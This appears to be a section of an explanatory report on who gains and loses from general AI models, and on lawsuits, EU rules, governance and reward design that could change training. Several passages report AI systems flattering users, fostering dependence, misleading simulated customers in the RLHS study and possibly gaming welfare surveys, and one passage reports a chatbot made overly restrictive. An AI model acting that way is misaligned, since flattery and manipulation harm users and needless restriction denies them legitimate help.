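A general model works best in the languages its developers collected the most text in and tested most carefully. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored 85.5% on a general-knowledge exam in English and 62% on the same exam translated into Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. Newer models have narrowed such gaps, but the gaps tend to be widest in languages with the least text to learn from.

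Speakers of these languages may also pay more for the worse service. Developers who build on a commercial model usually pay by the token, and tokenizers split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others. Petrov and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. At a fixed price per token, it would also cost up to 15 times as much.

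Companies aren't alone in neglecting these languages, since Ai2 also kept only English web pages. Researchers favour languages with well-known benchmarks because working on them brings academic prestige, much as Shopee favoured Thai and Malay for profit. A language spoken by a small, poor population offers neither prestige nor profit.

### Writers and artists

A developer may train a model on the work of writers and artists without paying them, and the model may then compete with them. Recent settlements and licences deal with the unpaid training. Evidence on the competition comes mainly from freelance marketplaces, where researchers can observe individual jobs and payments. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared freelancers on the site Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as copywriters and editors, with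 freelancers in less exposed occupations. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the exposed group got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best of them may have lost more than others.

The study covers only one marketplace during the first months of a model much weaker than today's. It provides little evidence about novelists or staff journalists. The losses may well have grown since then, but they could also have shifted as freelancers changed what they sell.

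The writers would have lost the same commissions to a non-profit model of the same quality, and perhaps more if it had been free. Commercial goals more directly affect whether the writers share in the gains. The company sells a product trained on their work and the client pays less for copy, but the freelancer receives no share of the revenue or savings unless a contract or court grants one.

### Data workers

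Training also depends on people who write, sort and grade examples. The accountants and lawyers who design practice tasks for AI laboratories can charge high fees because few people have their skills, while workers who label text for a filter have much less bargaining power.

In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, employed through the outsourcing company Sama, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The labels helped train a filter to keep such material from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, but the workers took home about $1.30 to $2. Several described lasting distress. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder observed that OpenAI disavowed responsibility for their pay and conditions because a subcontractor employed them. He compared this with Nike's early response to criticism of the factories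 that made its shoes.

Secrecy makes it easy for a company to distance itself in this way. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) explains that many firms treat their suppliers' names as strategic secrets, and that AI vendors sometimes conceal how much human labour their products need. Customers therefore can't easily choose a model whose workers were better paid.

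Any developer that wants a safe chatbot needs somebody to label unpleasant text, so a non-profit would also have created some of this work. But pay, counselling and shift length are decisions about cost. If OpenAI had required Sama to pay each worker another $5 an hour, 1,000 hours of labelling would have cost $5,000 more, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

### People who live near data centres

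People who live near a data centre share its water and electricity supplies, whether or not they use AI. The effects vary greatly from place to place. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Muldoon and colleagues describe protests by activists in Chile against new data centres in Santiago and water-intensive lithium mining in the Atacama Desert.

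Data centres can raise electricity bills for people hundreds of miles away. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, which totalled $14.7 billion. Utilities pass much of that cost on to households and businesses. Data centres also run ordinary websites and company software, so AI is responsible for only part of the increase.

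Data centres can pay large amounts in property tax, which may benefit residents, but some local governments give up part of that tax to attract them. Data centres also employ few people once they are built. One town may benefit from the tax while another downstream loses water and gets nothing in return.

Each reply would use about the same resources if a charity ran the same model on the same chips. A company even has a reason to reduce that use, since it pays for the electricity, and companies train small models for longer partly to make replies cheaper. But competition increases total resource use, because several firms each race to build their own capacity to train a leading model, where a single public laboratory might have built once and more slowly.

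### Who receives the benefits?

Generality is also why so many people benefit. A small business can use one subscription to draft its letters, check its contracts and translate its website, when it could never have commissioned software to do all three.

Studies have measured large gains on some of these tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals realistic writing tasks, such as press releases and short reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant. Staff with the assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average. The least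 experienced solved 34% more, while the most skilled gained little.

The workers don't necessarily keep these gains. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but their earnings and hours had hardly changed by 2024. The benefit must have gone to employers, to customers, or to the workers themselves as an easier day. Current models can do far more than those in all three studies, so the estimated gains are out of date, but the question of who keeps them still applies.

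Consumers have gained a great deal that national accounts don't record. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that American users said they would need to be paid an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. With an estimated 82 million users, that implies a benefit of about $97 billion a year, compared with some $7 billion in revenue for the main developers. Such survey answers are rough, but Zhao and colleagues' trial provides a modest check, because everyone who joined had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week.

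Cheap access to advice matters most to people who can't get it elsewhere. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or similar help. Among users in severe distress, the share was almost half. Younger people seem to rely on it less. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for this purpose. Nearly all of these chatbot users also got help from people, but about two-thirds wanted more support. How much the chatbots helped depends on the quality of their answers, which neither survey measured.

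Access has also broadened. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported in 2025 that the gap between men's and women's use was shrinking, and its 2026 update, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, describes an increasingly global user base. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its growth this way. Still, a company that wants to grow has a commercial reason to offer a free version, and many of the people who benefit from it could not have paid.

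The gains and the costs still go largely to different people. A student in Nairobi may get free tutoring from a model that a neighbour was paid less than $2 an hour to help make safe. A household in Ohio may save an afternoon's work with a chatbot but pay more for electricity, and the household next door pays the same higher rate without ever using one.

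## What could change what firms train their models to do?

People who are harmed by a model but don't buy it can't put pressure on its developer by switching to a competitor. Courts, legislators, directors and public funders could act on their behalf. Some proposed remedies would change the model's training data or rewards. Others would affect which version a firm releases, or only add a warning or a filter to the finished product.

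### Suing over a model's design

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, was a defective product. California courts use two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines say that GPT-4o fails both. They also claim negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death.

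Adam's parents allege that OpenAI built in features that encouraged dependence, including sycophancy, and gave the model conflicting instructions about self-harm. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT refused requests that infringed copyright. Only the complaint about sycophancy clearly concerns what training rewards. OpenAI could add a filter to end flagged conversations without changing those rewards. The parents are seeking damages and a court order for safeguards such as age checks, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*, but age checks wouldn't change the rewards either.

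OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service. A service provider is usually liable only for carelessness, while the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' case with eleven others, although the Raines opposed this. It also paused arguments about whether the claims were legally sound until a trial judge took over. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33 coordinated suits, and that whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question.

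After the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. She also held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had supplied computing infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*.

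Conway was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. A jury therefore never decided whether the design was defective.

Conway's distinction is hard to apply to a training reward. The weight that a firm gives users' approval is a design decision, but its effects appear only in what the model writes. A family can argue that the company designed its model to flatter users, and the company can reply that the family is really objecting to words. To win, the family would need evidence linking a training decision to the model's replies. Lawsuits can produce such evidence because courts can make companies hand over internal documents, as they did in the copyright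 cases over pirated books. But judges often keep commercial secrets sealed, and a settlement may end the case before the public learns what the firm rewarded.

Companies have changed their products after being sued. Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, and OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. These measures changed who could use the products and under what supervision. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, but it was facing bad publicity and pressure from regulators as well as lawsuits.

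The prospect of damages gives a firm a reason to change its training rewards only if it expects to pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a more flattering model earns an extra $60 million a year and seriously harms 100 people, causing each of them $2 million in harm. If one in five wins full compensation, the firm pays $40 million and still gains $20 million, although the harm totals $200 million. Liability is even weaker against small harms to many people, such as a slight increase in loneliness, because hardly anyone will sue over them.

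It also works poorly for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

That complaint, which Public Citizen and two other non-profits joined, asks a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The four groups sued on 12 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI agents and executives' own warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze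 Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. It also reports that, as of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

An injunction would act earlier than any other remedy because it would prevent the training run. But it would only restrict building stronger models, so companies could still choose what to reward in the models they already sell. The groups seeking it must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge, and a judge may think that only a legislature should halt an industry.

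Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI in October that bear more directly on flattery (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. OpenAI could respond to a charge of deception by changing its advertising, so the effect on training will depend on what the states demand in a judgment or settlement.

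### Software under European product law

The European Union has passed a law that answers the question dividing OpenAI and the Raines. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. The directive will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

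People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, without proving that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company remains liable for defects introduced by later updates under its control. That would cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o more flattering, if it injured someone.

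European courts may still have to distinguish a model's design from the content of its output, because the preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive excludes information from the meaning of "product". Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count as damage under the directive, so an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects can't use it to claim compensation for the rejection. No court has yet applied the directive to a chatbot.

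### Disclosing the data

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's template covers pretraining and post-training. Companies must name the main public datasets, say whether they licensed data or trained on users' conversations, and identify models that generated training text. For text collected by crawlers, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

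This helps a newspaper find out whether a developer used its website, but reveals much less about what the developer emphasised. Under the template, developers report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and don't have to give each source's weight in the final mix. A company could train on the same code several times, as the Olmo 3 team did, without changing its list of sources.

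A less noticed part of the EU's AI Act requires developers of most general-purpose models to document their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and to give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials could use this to ask whether developers reward a model for winning users' approval or bringing users back. But the public has no right to see the answers, and the Act doesn't limit how much weight developers can give either reward.

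It is too early to judge the effect of the disclosure duty, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Early signs were poor, since companies' average score in the transparency index fell in 2025, the year the duty began. Even a firm that complied fully could still choose its own data and rewards, within the limits of copyright and other laws. Disclosure can change training only if someone else, such as a customer or a court, acts on the information.

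### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

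A firm can meet most of these requirements with notices and a detector that runs beside the model, and still reward the model for bringing people back. An early draft of the Californian bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. It was the part most likely to affect training, though it would have been difficult to enforce because a useful chatbot also encourages more use.

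The reminders may do little for people who are attached to a chatbot and already know it is software. Referrals to crisis services have a clearer purpose. From July 2027, Californian operators must report how many referrals they make, but the count will not show whether the referrals helped.

### Can a board veto a reward weight?

Another approach is to change who controls the company. OpenAI's non-profit parent kept control when its business converted to a conventional for-profit structure in October 2025. Anthropic described its own arrangement in an October 2026 filing, before it sold shares to the public, and Fortune reported the details that month.

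| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can remove every director | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority |
| Their financial interest | The Foundation held about 26% of the company at conversion | Trustees may not directly own the company's shares |
| Who controls other shareholder votes | No single owner had a majority at conversion | The seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |

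Both companies are public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce that balance.

Either company's board could see a reward weight if it asked, because both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may inspect company records for purposes related to their role. A board can also overrule the executives it appoints. OpenAI's Foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release.

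Using this power is harder, because directors who meet a few times a year can't compare every candidate version of a model, and a weight of 0.1 would mean little to them without examples of the replies it produced. A board could instead make standing rules, for example that no version may be chosen on return visits alone, or that executives must report any increase in the reward for approval. Neither company has published such a rule.

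OpenAI's history gives little reason to think that non-profit control is enough. A non-profit controlled OpenAI throughout the GPT-4o episode and the company's later return to user signals. Legal authority can also fail in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

Anthropic's founders are better protected from investors who want faster growth, because public shareholders can't outvote them. The protection depends on the founders' judgement, and they still have to win customers and pay for computing power. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their personal gain from growth without affecting their votes. Their control lapses if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company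 can amend the arrangement.

### Why written rules leave gaps

Companies can also commit publicly to what they will train a model to do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe how their models should behave. Developers use these documents in post-training to write examples and judge replies, and outsiders can use them to check a model's behaviour against a stated standard. But OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the update that made its model flatter users.

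Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* helps to explain why better drafting can't solve the whole problem. People who write a contract can't foresee every situation. Describing even the foreseeable ones takes time, and a court may be unable to check some of the things they care about. Contracts still work because judges, customs and common sense supply the missing terms. If someone puts a vase in the way of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room, the worker walks round it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it.

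The Raines' complaint quotes rules from February 2025 under which ChatGPT must not encourage self-harm but also "should never change or quit the conversation" when someone discusses mental health. Both rules are sensible on their own, the second because a person in despair may feel rejected if a chatbot suddenly stops replying. Neither covers a long conversation that is itself making things worse. The Raines call the rules contradictory. The problem could also be a gap of the kind that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, which a human counsellor would fill by calling for help.

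More rules would close some gaps but create new conflicts, so a developer also needs people who can notice bad results and revise the training. Publishing the rules makes it easier for outsiders to notice bad results too. It also gives plaintiffs evidence, as it did here, which may tempt companies to write vaguer rules.

### Rewarding what is good for users

A developer could change the reward by asking people to rate an answer after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, with chatbots that advised simulated customers about products, restaurants and courses. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to give customers too favourable an impression, so customers' satisfaction rose while the real benefit to them fell. Training produced more useful advice when the raters first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether a product had the feature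 the customer needed. This is direct evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns, although a bad purchase is much easier to simulate than a friendship that ends after bad advice.

Real outcomes arrive slowly. If someone feels lonelier after a month and 200 conversations, training software can't tell which replies were responsible. Welfare is easier to use when choosing between finished versions, because a company can randomly assign users to each and survey them later. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

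16/d²

Detecting a difference of 0.05, half the effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial, requires about 6,400 people in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Sample size is therefore not the main obstacle to such tests, although unhappy users may be less likely to answer a survey.

Firms can game welfare measures too. If a firm selects models by whether users say they were helped, a model could learn to persuade users that it helped them even when it didn't. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that left them less willing to repair a quarrel. A company could also survey only the people who still use its product. Outside researchers could reduce these problems by choosing the questions, surveying former users as well, and measuring things the model has less influence over, such as time spent with friends. But Goodhart's law would still apply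 if developers trained on these measures for years.

### Publicly funded models

Governments can fund models whose developers don't depend on repeat customers. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released one such model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not in English, covering more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. They also removed pages from old web crawls if the sites' owners had since blocked AI crawlers.

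Apertus, a publicly funded model trained partly on Romansh, is good evidence that public money can change which data developers choose, since few companies would expect to profit from Romansh. Its developers still took much of their text from Hugging Face's filtered web collections, so they broke only partly with commercial practice. Apertus also did not match the best commercial models of its time. A public model puts pressure on companies only if enough people use it, which would require continued spending on computing power and on a product people like. Governments could also misuse control of a popular model, so public funding needs protection from political interference.

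### Small firms and users' choices

Complying with rules takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If documents and legal advice cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), that is 40% of revenue for a start-up earning $5 million and 0.01% for a company earning $20 billion. Lighter duties for small firms help, such as Europe's shorter list of domains. But a small companion app can seriously harm its users, so exempting it from safety rules is harder to defend than excusing it from paperwork. Rules that apply only above a certain number of users would protect many start-ups but miss apps with a few very dependent users.

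Protecting some users can restrict others. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the limits and "treat adult users like adults", and said that a chatbot should act like a friend only if the user wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". Age checks also affect adults, who may have to identify themselves before asking a private question.

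This objection is strong against a rule that ends every conversation about suicide. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and some may have nobody else to tell. The Raines cite a letter in which a group of clinicians recommended a milder response. The chatbot would immediately tell users that it is not human and that they should contact a trusted person or a crisis line.

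The objection is much weaker against changing a hidden reward. Users don't choose the weight a company puts on their approval, and most don't know it exists. A firm could make the default model franker and let adults select a warmer one. Letting them choose deliberately would respect their preferences better than inferring those preferences from a thumbs-up. The firm would then have to decide whether the warmer model may also agree with a user who is wrong.
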